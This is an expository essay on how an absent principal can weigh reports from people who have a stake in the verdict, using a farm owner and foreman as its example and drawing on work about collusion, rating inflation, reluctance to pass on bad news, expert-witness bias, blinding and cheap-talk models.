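# Judging an Agent Through Reports from People with a Stake in the Verdict

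## Judging an agent you cannot watch

In economics, a principal is a person or body that has someone else do work, and the agent is the one who does it. Shareholders are principals to the director of their company, and a ministry is principal to the firm that builds its ships. The agent may be a person, an organisation or an AI system. The principal has to judge how well the agent performed, then decide whether to pay, promote or dismiss the agent, or carry on as before. A principal who cannot watch the work depends on a reporter, meaning anyone else who observes the agent and tells the principal about it. Very often the reporter stands to gain or lose from the principal's verdict.

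Suppose a farm's owner lives abroad and a manager runs the farm for her. A foreman works beside the manager every day and writes to the owner regularly about the crops, the animals and the state of the buildings. At the end of any year she judges good, the owner pays the manager a bonus, and the foreman gets a share of it. The owner is the principal, the manager the agent and the foreman the reporter. The foreman knows nearly everything the owner wants to know, but he also earns more whenever she thinks well of the manager, whatever happened in the fields.

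George Washington had much the same arrangement at Mount Vernon, his estate in Virginia. While he was away, his chief overseer sent him weekly reports from the overseers of the separate farms. According to Infoplease's *The True George Washington*, these accounted for each labourer's time, the crops planted and gathered, and every gain or loss of livestock. In his *Circular to William Stuart, Hiland Crow, and Henry McCoy*, written from Philadelphia in July 1793, Washington told three overseers that he had to have someone on the spot to pass these reports on and explain why any order had not been carried out. That December, in his *Letter from George Washington to William Pearce*, he complained to Pearce, his manager, of the overseers' "insufferable conduct". He admitted in the same sentence that he could not tell how far their conduct, or the difficulty of getting seed, would affect his plan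 for buckwheat. He thought Pearce might be better able to inform him later. Either problem could cause a poor crop, and from Philadelphia the result would look the same.

The overseers wrote those reports, not the enslaved people who worked under them and presumably saw most of their conduct. *I Require No More of Them Than Others Do* (Mitchell, 2022) describes the case of Jenny, an enslaved teenaged girl who died in childbirth on the estate in August 1794.

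### Why principals rely on reporters

Distance is the plainest reason an owner cannot watch an agent. An owner who can visit can inspect the work himself. In *De Agricultura*, his Roman farming manual, Cato advised the owner to look over the fields first and call for the overseer's report the next day. If too little seemed to have been done, the owner was to calculate for himself how much time the work needed. Cato expected excuses (sick slaves, truants, bad weather, compulsory work on the public roads), any of which might be true. The owner abroad can still do the calculation, but she has not seen the fields, and her figures come from the foreman.

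A principal who lacks expertise may be unable to judge the work even when present. The owner could stand in the barn and still not know whether a cow is ill. *Experts* (2001), a paper by the philosopher Alvin Goldman on how laypeople can choose between rival specialists, assumes that limits of time, cost or ability keep most people from becoming experts before they have to decide. Even a competent principal who is present may lack the time to supervise, because watching the agent all day would take as long as doing the work. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), by the economist Jean Tirole, treats delegated supervision as a general feature of economic life. Its examples of three-party chains include a government, its defence department and a contractor; the economics profession, a doctoral adviser and a student; and a restaurant owner, a maître d' and a waiter.

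Tirole distinguished what a person observes because of their position from what that person reports. The foreman's view of a flooded field is the first kind of information, and his letter about it is the second. The two can differ only if the foreman can misrepresent what he saw, and a principal who depends on him has usually given him that ability. According to Tirole, someone in the middle can cover for an agent by overstating the agent's effort, overrating the result, or understating the opportunities the agent had. The foreman does the last of these when he writes that nobody could have grown a better crop in such a spring.

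People with nothing to gain tend to know less, so a principal loses information by listening only to them. The foreman is well informed because he works next to the manager, and the same closeness gives him a share in the bonus, a friendship to protect and some responsibility for the work being judged. Tirole cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly and found it very hard to get information about the workshops from foremen, who mostly sided with their workers.

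The best measurement of this trade-off comes from medical research funding. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied the committees of scientists that assess grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work, and measured a project's quality by the citations it later earned. Close reviewers were both better informed about projects in their own area and more biased in favour of them. On balance, the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. The American Economic Association's summary of the study, *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), reports her estimate that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%.

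That is a narrow margin, and it comes from an easier setting than the farm. A close reviewer at the institutes sits on a committee with other people, whereas the owner has one foreman. Closeness also doesn't always make reviewers generous. Krisch reports in *Tough Crowd*, a news article on a study of peer review at scientific journals, that the harshest criticism often came from the reviewers who knew the field best. So the owner has reason to keep reading the foreman's letters, but she cannot tell from his closeness alone whether they are too generous or too harsh.

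### Stakes, false reports and honest distortion

A stake is whatever a reporter gains or loses depending on the principal's verdict. The foreman's obvious stake is his share of the bonus. He may also expect to lose his post if the owner dismisses the manager, or he may like the manager and dread the quarrel a frank letter would start. But if he hopes to become manager himself, he gains from a bad verdict.

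Misreports and omissions are two ways a stake can spoil a report, and they call for different remedies. A misreport is a statement that the reporter knows to be false. For example, a foreman might write to a farm's absent owner that the manager has repaired the barn roof, knowing that it still leaks. A visitor could expose this by inspecting the roof. An omission leaves out true information that would change the verdict. The foreman might accurately describe a record wheat harvest but not mention that a third of the sheep died in March. Checking each statement in that letter would not reveal the omission, because every statement is true.

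The remaining case is sincere bias, a distorted judgment that the reporter honestly believes. The foreman blames the weeds in a field on a wet summer, though in a neighbour's field he would blame neglect. Because he believes what he writes, a penalty for lying gives him no reason to change it. Goldman's example is an expert who regularly testifies for the defence in a certain type of lawsuit. Her future work depends on giving strong testimony now, and her opinions may become less accurate while remaining sincere. He also cited a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The difference could be due to lying, sincere bias, or companies paying mainly for studies of drugs they already expect to do well, and the figures do not show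 which. Similarly, a principal who sees only favourable letters cannot tell why they are favourable.

How easily a principal can catch these faults depends on whether the information is hard or soft. Hard information is evidence that she can verify once she sees it, so the reporter can omit it but cannot invent it. A signed receipt from the grain merchant is hard if the owner can telephone the merchant to check it. Soft information is a claim or opinion that the principal cannot verify, such as the foreman's remark that the manager handles the seasonal workers well, and it is open to all three faults.

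Writers on finance use "hard" and "soft" differently. In *Information*, Liberti and Petersen (2019) define hard information as quantitative, easy to store and possible to pass on impersonally. By their definition "412 sacks of wheat" is hard whatever its source, but by the one used here it is soft if the foreman did the counting and nobody else can check it. An owner may trust figures from a foreman with a stake in the verdict simply because numbers seem more reliable than descriptions.

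In the extreme case, soft information from an interested reporter is worthless. Tirole imagined a worker who makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer who inspects a sample and reports the faults, while the employer sees only that the parts arrive. An engineer on a fixed wage has no reason to lie. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the two do best to underreport the faults and share the gain, and the employer gains nothing from having an engineer. Tirole noted that this result depends on the employer having no other sign of quality. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) later showed that soft reports keep some value when the colluders do not know all of each other's information, which makes it harder for them to agree on a bargain. The foreman and the manager know each other's business rather well,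 so the farm is closer to Tirole's case.

### Two neighbouring problems

An agent can mislead a principal without any help from a reporter. Suppose a farm's owner pays the manager by the tonne of wheat sold, and gets that figure straight from the merchant. The manager can raise it by selling the grain meant for next year's seed, or by sowing wheat in every field until the soil gives out. The figure is still correct, but it is no longer a good sign of good management, because the manager is trying to raise it at the farm's expense. The owner needs a better measure. An interested reporter is a separate problem. The foreman may flatter a lazy manager who has never thought of gaming a measure, or run down an honest one whose job he wants. The two problems can occur together, as when the manager exhausts the soil and the foreman does not mention it.

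Careless errors, unlike self-interested ones, tend to average out over many reports. A careless foreman misreads the scales or copies a figure into the wrong column, and his errors fall on both sides of the truth. Suppose his weekly count of sacks is typically off by 10, too high as often as too low, with each week's error independent of the last. Averaged over 25 weekly letters, the typical error shrinks to 2 sacks. If an interested foreman adds 10 sacks every week, the average is 10 too high whether he sends 25 letters or 250. In general, if every report carries the same inflation *b*, and the careless errors are independent with a standard deviation of *σ*, the expected squared error of the average of *n* reports is *b*² + *σ*²/*n*, so more reports reduce only the second term.

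Adding more reporters does not help either if they share the stake. Suppose the farm's bookkeeper also gets part of the bonus and confirms what the foreman wrote. Goldman worked out that a second opinion adds to a first only if the second person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. He was discussing followers who repeat a leader's views, but the condition also applies to the bookkeeper, whose agreement adds nothing if she would praise the year whether or not it went well.

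Carelessness and interest are harder to separate than this arithmetic suggests, because careless errors don't always average out. Scales that always read heavy, for example, bias every report even though nobody intended it. Interest still affects whether the fault gets fixed. A foreman with a share in the bonus has a reason to leave the scales alone, whereas a disinterested one will thank the person who points out the problem.

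### Interested witnesses in philosophy

People have long distrusted witnesses who have a stake in the outcome. The best-known philosophical statement of this distrust is in *Of Miracles*, a section of David Hume's *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), where he argued that testimony could hardly ever establish a miracle. Millican (2025) notes in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* that both the meaning and the merit of that argument remain highly controversial, but Hume's remarks on ordinary witnesses are useful independently of it.

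Hume held that no kind of reasoning is more common or more necessary to human life than reasoning from what others report. People trust reports, in his view, because experience has shown them that reports usually match the facts. Memory is tolerably good, most people incline to the truth, and they are ashamed to be caught lying. Trust should therefore vary with experience, and Hume listed circumstances that ought to lower it, including witnesses who contradict each other, who are few or of doubtful character, who hesitate or protest too violently, or who "have an interest in what they affirm". For Hume, an interest reduces the force of testimony, sometimes to nothing, but it has to be weighed with the other circumstances. When a man tells him something incredible, he asks whether it is more likely that the man should "deceive or be deceived" than that the thing happened, so he considers honest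 error as well as lying.

He also wanted witnesses whose reputations would suffer badly if anyone detected a falsehood, and who described events so public that detection was unavoidable. By that standard, a stake can count in a reporter's favour if it is a stake in being right. He observed too that a story everyone rejects where it began may be accepted as certain a thousand miles away, because nobody who could contradict it has the contacts or the standing to do so. Similarly, the foreman's neighbours may laugh at his account of the harvest, but the owner may still believe it because they do not write to the owner.

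Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that can help a layperson judge between two experts who disagree: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials, evidence of interests and biases, and past track records. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for policy makers, lists nearly the same five as questions. Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence and interests were often among the easiest to discover. In his view, if a layperson has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and nothing else to go on, they are justified in trusting the other more. He worried more about a bias shared by a whole profession than about one person's fee, because a shared bias is harder for an outsider to see and undermines colleagues' agreement as evidence.

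The owner would be better off with two experts to compare, as in Goldman's case, but she has only her foreman, and a rule for ranking witnesses does not tell her how far to believe him. She first has to find out what the foreman, and anyone else who writes to her, stands to gain or lose by her verdict. Then she can work out how far a letter from such a person should change her mind, which she can partly calculate for the foreman's letters. She also has to allow for information lost before he wrote, because he gets some of his news from others. After that, she can choose and pay her reporters better, and check what they tell her against evidence they do not control. A company that judges an AI model by its own employees' reports has to take the same steps in the same order, and so do outside evaluators who rely on those employees for information.

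## What each reporter stands to gain or lose

The absent owner can work out the foreman's stake before she opens his letter. For each person who writes to her about the manager, she notes what would happen to the writer if she judged the manager good, and what would happen if she judged the manager bad. The difference between the two outcomes is the writer's stake. If she reads the letter first, she may look for a motive only when she dislikes the contents, and so trust flattering letters too easily.

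### Listing the stakes

She should check at least six kinds of stake for each writer. A stake can make a report more favorable to the manager than the facts warrant, or less favorable.

| Stake | Example on the farm | Likely push |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | The foreman gets a share of the manager's bonus | Up |
| Promotion | The foreman hopes for the manager's post if it falls vacant | Down |
| Reputation | A land agent recommended the manager to the owner | Up |
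| Friendship | The bookkeeper has been close to the manager for years | Up |
| Fear of conflict | The foreman has to work beside the manager after sending a frank letter | Up |
| Rivalry | The manager of the next estate competes with this one for the same customers | Down |

Pay is the easiest stake to find because it appears in a contract. To find the others, the owner has to ask who recommended the manager, who is friendly with whom, and who applied for the job last time. Sometimes nearly all the reporters have the same stake, as when an AI company surveys its own staff about a new model and they may hold shares in the company.

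One person can also stand to gain from either verdict. Suppose a good verdict brings the foreman £1,000 from the bonus. After a bad verdict, the owner would dismiss the manager, and the foreman would have a one in ten chance of getting a post worth an extra £6,000 to him. That chance is worth £600 on average, so a good verdict is worth £400 more to him than a bad one. If the owner then mentions that she likes to promote her own staff, and his chance rises to one in three, the chance is worth £2,000. A bad verdict is now worth £1,000 more to him than a good one, which gives him a reason to write harshly even though his share of the bonus hasn't changed.

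The owner cannot measure friendship or the fear of a quarrel exactly, but she can record which way each would bias the letter and whether it seems large or small. Where two large stakes conflict, she should record that she does not know which way the letter is biased.

### Ratings that decide pay and promotion

Staff appraisal allows a direct test of how much stakes matter, because supervisors rate their staff for different purposes. Some ratings decide pay, promotion or dismissal, while others go only to researchers or help the employee improve. The psychologists Taylor and Wherry predicted in 1951 that supervisors would be more generous when the rating had consequences. Roughly half the later studies supported this prediction.

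*Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) pooled 22 studies that had deliberately varied the purpose of the rating, with a total sample of 57,775. Ratings that decided pay or promotion averaged 0.25 standard deviations higher than those given for research or training, or 0.32 after correcting for the unreliability of such ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.32 means the average rating given for pay or promotion is higher than about 63% of those given for research or training.

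Jawahar and Williams suggest that a supervisor may raise a rating to avoid an unpleasant conversation, get a subordinate a pay rise, or encourage someone who is struggling. None of these motives requires a cash reward for the supervisor, so ratings can rise even without a stake as obvious as the foreman's bonus.

The gap was larger where the consequences were real. It was 0.41 in workplaces and other field settings but 0.09 in laboratories, though only six of the studies took place in laboratories, so that figure is uncertain. It was 0.50 when the raters came from organisations and 0.22 when they were students. The gap was also larger when superiors rated their subordinates (0.40) than when subordinates rated their superiors (0.09). The foreman reports on his superior, but the smaller gap may not apply to him, because companies generally use upward ratings for feedback, and a subordinate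 who shares his superior's bonus has a stake that ordinary upward appraisal lacks.

Three very large studies supplied 92% of the total sample, so Jawahar and Williams weighted every study equally to keep those three from deciding the result. They found that the gap varied widely between settings, and estimated that 95% of settings would have a true gap between −0.46 and 1.11. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the ratings with consequences were the harsher ones in about one setting in five.

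As Jawahar and Williams summarise it, a 1987 study by Longenecker, Sims and Gioia found that managers sometimes inflated ratings to reward subordinates they liked, encourage loyalty or promote their own agendas, and sometimes marked down rebellious subordinates whose work was good. In *Delving into the Dark Side*, Gioia and Longenecker (1994) described the appraisal of executives as the most politicised event in organisational life, so a principal should not expect franker reports about more senior agents.

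A manager who gives a good worker a low rating as punishment is misreporting, because the manager knows the rating is false. The pooled gap is harder to classify, because a supervisor might sincerely see more merit in someone whose pay is at issue. But Jawahar and Williams cite earlier researchers who argued that managers recognise poor performance well enough, and that the difficulty is getting them to rate it accurately. If so, much of the gap comes from ratings that the raters themselves do not believe.

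### Keeping quiet about bad news

Reporters also leave things out, even when they have very little to gain. In 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's online reference article *The MUM Effect*, they designed an experiment to show that the badness of the news was enough to put people off sharing it. They tried to exclude other explanations, such as how the recipient had previously treated the messenger, their respective roles, the messenger's own connection with the news, and any obvious reward or punishment for delivering it.

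*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes later experiments that removed the relationship between messenger and recipient by "losing" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Each card carried a message that was good or bad for its intended recipient, and either important or trivial. Finders returned more of the good messages than the bad ones, but only when the message was important. This happened in every city except Madrid. The finders had no pay, promotion or friendship at stake, and could simply do nothing. If the foreman behaves the same way, the owner is most likely to miss bad news when it is important.

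Researchers disagree about why people hold back bad news. They may fear looking bad, or they may dislike upsetting someone. *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) describes this reluctance, known as the MUM effect, as a robust finding. It compared close friends with strangers to separate concern for the other person from concern for oneself. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 people, the recipient contacted the messenger face to face, by text message or by email. Messengers were more reluctant to share bad news than good, whichever channel the recipient used. If they had worried mainly about how they looked, they would presumably have found it easier to answer a text message than a person in the room. The researchers concluded that a private fear of distressing the recipient fitted their results better, although earlier work had pointed the other way.

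The owner would miss this stake if she only compared the two verdicts. The foreman finds it unpleasant to tell her that a third of her sheep have died, whatever she then decides about the manager. She should therefore also ask how hard it is for each writer to give her bad news, which depends partly on how she reacts. The experiments apply best to news about the recipient's own losses. They apply less well to a foreman who has to report that the manager is lazy, since that news is worse for the manager than for the owner.

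### Experts who know which side hired them

Sincere bias is harder to demonstrate, but it can be studied in expert witnesses. American courts let each side hire its own experts and expect those experts to be impartial. Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, for instance, estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the scores these experts give an offender depend on which side hired them.

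*Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an elaborate deception. Researchers offered experienced practitioners a two-day workshop on risk assessment if they would then do paid consulting for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large batch of cases. Weeks later the experts came back, met a real attorney and scored offenders' files. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence, but all 108 paid experts reviewed the same four files.

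Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, and the difference was larger when scoring required more judgement. Short (2024) gives the results for each instrument in *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*. On the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which requires a clinician to rate personality traits, the statistically significant differences ranged from 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations. At 0.85, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 times out of 100, compared with 50 if scoring were unbiased. On the Static-99R, a more standardised tool, the differences ranged from 0.14 to 0.42 and were not statistically significant.

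Short describes an earlier study by Murrie and colleagues of 23 sexual violence trials in Texas, in which prosecution experts scored offenders 1.03 standard deviations higher than defence experts did. But lawyers choose their experts and may pick people who already favour their side, so court records could not show whether being hired by one side changed the scores. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) explain in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that random assignment removes that possibility, so the gap in the experiment must have come from the experts' beliefs about who had hired them.

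In real cases, how reporters are selected probably matters too. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed forensic psychologists about death penalty work. Of the 206 who completed the survey, 68% would take cases from the prosecution, the defence and the court. But those who supported the death penalty less were more likely to refuse prosecution work. The farm's owner should therefore ask who appointed the foreman. If the manager did, the foreman may have favoured the manager from the start.

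The experts' later comments suggest that many were unaware of any bias, but the researchers could not be sure, and a consultant who hopes for more work might knowingly skew a score. In follow-up surveys, Murrie and Boccaccini found that experts knew about the problem in general but often had a "blind spot" about themselves. Murrie told Pacific Standard, for its article *Bias in the Court*, that the researchers had even sent participants their scores for comparison. Public employees still thought private practitioners were the vulnerable ones, while older and younger experts blamed each other. Not every expert showed the bias, so a principal cannot assume that any particular expert has it.

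Later experiments have given mixed results. Short asked 82 people to judge how coercive a police interrogation had been, and those who had also read material from one side tended to agree with that side. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, recruited 159 psychologists and psychology students who knew how to assess witness credibility. Each read the same ambiguous case of suspected child sexual abuse, on behalf of the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The three groups' credibility ratings did not differ significantly. The defence group relied more than the victim's group on evidence against the allegation, but the difference only just reached statistical significance. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier projects that used the same materials and letters from lawyers. Sauerland and colleagues found the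 bias, but Arbiyah and colleagues did not.

These replications used weaker methods than the original. An online participant who reads a letter and earns a few euros has less reason to feel part of a team than a practitioner who meets an attorney and is paid $400 a day. The 2013 result is therefore still good evidence that experienced people can lean towards whoever hired them, but its largest effects may not be typical.

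An expert can also score an offender accurately and still slant the report. In *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015) surveyed 109 evaluators and found that they reported and interpreted scores differently depending on which side they usually worked for. The foreman could similarly give a correct figure for the harvest but compare it with the worst year on record instead of the average one.

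### Assessors who know which patients had the treatment

Clinical trials allow a cleaner comparison, because two people can assess the same patient. In a trial, some patients get a new treatment and others do not, and an assessor later judges the outcome, such as whether a wound has healed. A blinded assessor does not know which patients got the treatment. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, that used both blinded and unblinded assessors for the same outcome.

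They compared odds ratios. The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number for whom it succeeded, and the odds ratio divides the odds in the treated group by the odds in the control group. A lower ratio makes the treatment look better. On average, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the ratio from blinded assessors, an exaggeration of 36%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.43 to 0.96, which is compatible with an average exaggeration of anywhere from 4% to 57%.

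Unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures than blinded ones in both groups, 18% fewer among control patients and 35% fewer among treated patients. They exaggerated the new treatment's benefit by being more generous to the patients who received it, not by marking the control group down.

Very few judgements had to change to produce this bias. In the trials with the relevant data, blinded and unblinded assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients, and in a typical trial, reclassifying about 3% of patients would have removed the bias. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and the blinded assessor records 20 failures with the treatment and 30 without it. The odds ratio is (20/80) ÷ (30/70), or 0.58. If an unblinded assessor gives five of the treated failures the benefit of the doubt, only 5 of the 200 verdicts change, but the odds ratio falls by 29%, to (15/85) ÷ (30/70), or 0.41.

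Bias does not always favour the new treatment. One of the 21 trials compared a new pill with an established intravenous drug for an eye infection, and the unblinded assessors probably favoured the old drug. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advised against using the average bias they found as a correction factor, since nobody can safely predict the size or direction of the bias in a particular trial. They also found no significant link between the bias and how involved an assessor was in the trial. Their result therefore shows that knowing the treatment distorts judgement, but not that a personal stake causes the distortion.

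Later reviews suggest a smaller effect. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) pooled studies that had compared assessors within the same trials. Across 83 trials, they found a ratio of 0.86 instead of 0.64, an exaggeration of 14%, and had moderate confidence in that figure. Some comparisons between separate trials show no effect. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a ratio of 1.01 when objective and subjective outcomes are pooled. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, an analysis of 858 trials, reports a ratio of 1.00 for harmful side effects and nearly the same ratio for subjective harms.

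Comparisons within a trial deserve more weight because separate trials differ in many ways besides blinding. Even so, 0.86 is a safer guide than 0.64. The bias is likely to be smallest where assessors have little to interpret, as with deaths, so the owner should worry less about the foreman's count of dead sheep than about his opinion of the flock's condition.

### Matching the remedy to the distortion

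Penalties can deter misreports, because a reporter chooses to make them. Suppose the foreman gains *g* from a false statement if the owner never discovers it. If she discovers it, which happens with probability *p*, he loses that gain and pays a penalty *L*. He does better by telling the truth when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*g*. If falsely writing that the barn roof no longer leaks is worth £1,000 to him, and a visitor has a one in ten chance of inspecting it, the penalty has to exceed £9,000. The owner would be unlikely to be able to collect that much from a foreman. If the chance of an inspection is one in two, anything over £1,000 is enough. Penalties therefore need checks to work, such as the repeat measurements that researchers used to test pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

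A misreport shows up in the record when a statement conflicts with something the reporter cannot alter, such as the roof itself or the grain merchant's receipt. A reporter's private notes can also reveal one. If the foreman's diary describes a poor harvest and his letter describes a good one, he did not believe what he wrote in the letter.

Penalties for false statements don't deter omissions and may encourage them, because a foreman who fears punishment for an error can protect himself by writing less. The owner can deal with this by asking direct questions. If she asks how many sheep died in March, the foreman has to give the true number, give a false one that she can punish, or visibly refuse to answer. The question may also make it easier for him to tell the truth, because he no longer has to volunteer the bad news. George Washington's overseers had to fill in livestock figures every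 week, so they could not leave out a dead animal simply by writing about something else.

The owner cannot ask about a problem she has not imagined, so she needs to give the foreman a duty to disclose, such as a rule that he must tell her within a week of anything that costs the farm more than £500. If she later learns of an unreported loss, she can hold him to the rule even if his letters contained no false statements.

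The owner has to find omissions by looking for subjects that drop out, as when the foreman reports the number of lambs every spring until one year he writes about the orchard instead. She can notice this only if she knows what the report should have included. The postcard researchers could count the missing bad news because they knew how many cards they had left on the trains and buses. A form with the same headings every week similarly lets the owner see which subjects are missing.

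Penalties and questions do little about sincere bias, and appeals to conscience also have a poor record. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* notes that forensic evaluators name willpower and introspection as correctives, and that they see more bias in their colleagues than in themselves. Short told some participants about an expert witness's duty and found no reduction in bias, although an experiment with only 38 people could have missed a modest benefit. Otzipka and Volbert report that Sauerland and colleagues had no success asking people to consider information on both sides. In their own study, Otzipka and Volbert had participants use a grid to mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with three explanations of the case, but this made no significant difference to participants' ratings or to the evidence they relied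 on.

Blinding removes the knowledge that causes the bias, so it does not depend on the reporter's self-control. The owner could send an agronomist photographs of fields from several farms without saying which farm is hers. She cannot blind the foreman this way. She might hide from him that a particular letter will affect the bonus, but Jawahar and Williams warn that collecting ratings for one stated purpose and using them for another would work only once at best, and could be dishonest. She would do better to ask the foreman for things that leave little room for interpretation, such as counts, dates and photographs, and have someone without a stake judge what they mean.

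A single letter seldom reveals sincere bias, and the foreman's diary will not help, because it agrees with the letter. Sincere bias shows up as a consistent lean on matters of judgement. The owner can see it only by comparing the foreman's verdicts with those of someone who judged the same things without knowing whose they were. She should compare the direction of their disagreements as well as how often they agree, because the assessors in the clinical trials agreed about most patients and the treatments still looked better than they were.

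## How much an interested report is worth

To work out how far the foreman's letter should change her mind, the owner needs to know which way he leans and how often he would write the same letter about a good manager and about a bad one. If he would write it equally often about both, the letter gives her no evidence about the manager, however sincere it is.

### Praise from a neutral foreman and from an interested one

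Suppose that before the foreman's letter arrives, the owner thinks the manager is as likely to be good as bad. She can picture 200 farms like hers, 100 with good managers and 100 with bad ones. A neutral foreman, who has no share in any bonus, sometimes makes mistakes, so he praises 90% of good managers and 20% of bad ones. Across the 200 farms, neutral foremen would praise 90 good managers and 20 bad ones. Since 90 of those 110 managers are good, a favourable letter from a neutral foreman should raise her confidence that the manager is good from 50% to about 82%.

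A foreman with a share in the bonus praises a good manager 98% of the time and a bad one 70% of the time. Given 100 good managers and 100 bad ones, he would praise 98 of the good and 70 of the bad. His praise should therefore raise confidence that a manager is good from 50% to only 98/168, or about 58%.

| Foreman | Letter | Good managers | Bad managers | Chance that the manager is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
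| Neutral | Praise | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| Neutral | Criticism | 10 | 80 | 11% |
| Interested | Praise | 98 | 70 | 58% |
| Interested | Criticism | 2 | 30 | 6% |

Using Bayes' rule, the owner updates her odds that the manager did well by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the letter is if he did well than if he did badly. The ratio for praise is 90/20, or 4.5, from the neutral foreman and 98/70, or 1.4, from the interested one. If she was 80% confident before the letter, her odds were 4 to 1, and praise from the interested foreman would raise them only to 5.6 to 1, or about 85%.

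She can also measure the worth of each foreman's letters by how often they lead her to the right verdict. If she always accepts the neutral foreman's opinion, she judges 170 of the 200 managers correctly, or 85%. With the interested foreman, she judges 128 correctly, or 64%. With no letters, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. The interested foreman's stake removes most, but not all, of the benefit of his letters.

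In practice the owner has to estimate these percentages, perhaps from his earlier letters about years whose results she later learned. How often he praises bad managers matters most. If he praises 90% of them instead of 70%, his praise raises her confidence only to 52%.

Many stock-market analysts in the 1990s worked for banks that were seeking business from the companies the analysts rated. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation on conflicts of interest, cites research that "Buy" recommendations outnumbered "Sell" recommendations by about 6 to 1 early in the decade and 50 to 1 by its end. Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in 2001, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated its shares "Buy" or "Strong Buy". An investor who knew how rarely analysts gave lower ratings would have learned little from those.

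### Statements against interest

The interested foreman's criticism should lower the owner's confidence to about 6%, further than the neutral foreman's would. A bad verdict costs the interested foreman money, so he seldom criticises a manager who doesn't deserve it. In general, a statement against the reporter's own interest deserves more weight than the same statement from someone with nothing to lose.

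Such statements are also rare. The interested foremen criticise only 32 of the 200 managers, and 70 bad managers go uncriticised. The owner should act on a critical letter, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that a manager is good.

If the foreman is hoping for the manager's job, his praise becomes stronger evidence than his criticism. Suppose he criticises 98% of bad managers and 70% of good ones. His criticism then lowers the owner's confidence that the manager is good only to about 42%, while his praise raises it to about 94%. An owner who knew about the foreman's share of the bonus but not about his ambition would give his criticism far too much weight.

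A foreman can also exploit the rule by admitting to a small problem. Cain cites a 2005 study in which company managers who disclosed bad news about future earnings seemed more credible, at least in the short term. The foreman could confess to a broken gate so that the owner believes him about the harvest. The gate doesn't threaten his bonus, so the confession is not really against his interest.

### How much a biased reporter can credibly say

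The percentages in the example are based on the assumption that the foreman's habits are fixed. A calculating foreman would choose his words according to how he expects the owner to interpret them, and she would interpret them knowing that. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the recipient cannot verify it, so the foreman's soft information is cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk and showed that a biased reporter can still convey something true, provided he is vague.

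Their best-known example fits the farm with a little adjustment. Let *m* be the true quality of the manager's year on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The foreman knows *m*. The owner reads his letter and chooses a rating *y*. Her loss is (*y* − *m*)², so she wants the rating to match the truth. His loss is (*y* − *m* − *b*)², so he wants the rating to exceed the truth by *b*, his bias, which they both know.

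Suppose *b* is 0.1. If the owner believed any figure the foreman gave, he would report a year of quality 0.5 as 0.6. She would anticipate this and subtract 0.1, so he would write 0.7, and she would subtract more. Because each would keep adjusting to the other, no exact figure he gave could be credible.

Two vague messages can be credible. Suppose the foreman writes "poor year" if the quality is below 0.3 and "good year" if it is above. The owner's best rating is the middle of each range, which is 0.15 for a poor year and 0.65 for a good one. When the quality is exactly 0.3, the foreman wants a rating of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so he doesn't mind which message he sends. When the quality is 0.2, he wants a rating of 0.3. Writing "good year" would overshoot that by 0.35, while "poor year" falls only 0.15 short, so he tells the truth.

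The same reasoning gives the greatest possible number of messages. At each dividing point, the foreman must be indifferent between the ratings on either side. Because he wants a rating above the truth, this works only if each range is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest range has length *a*, the lengths of *N* ranges add up to *Na* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), and this total has to equal 1. The lowest range must have some length, so *N* messages can be credible only if

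2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1.

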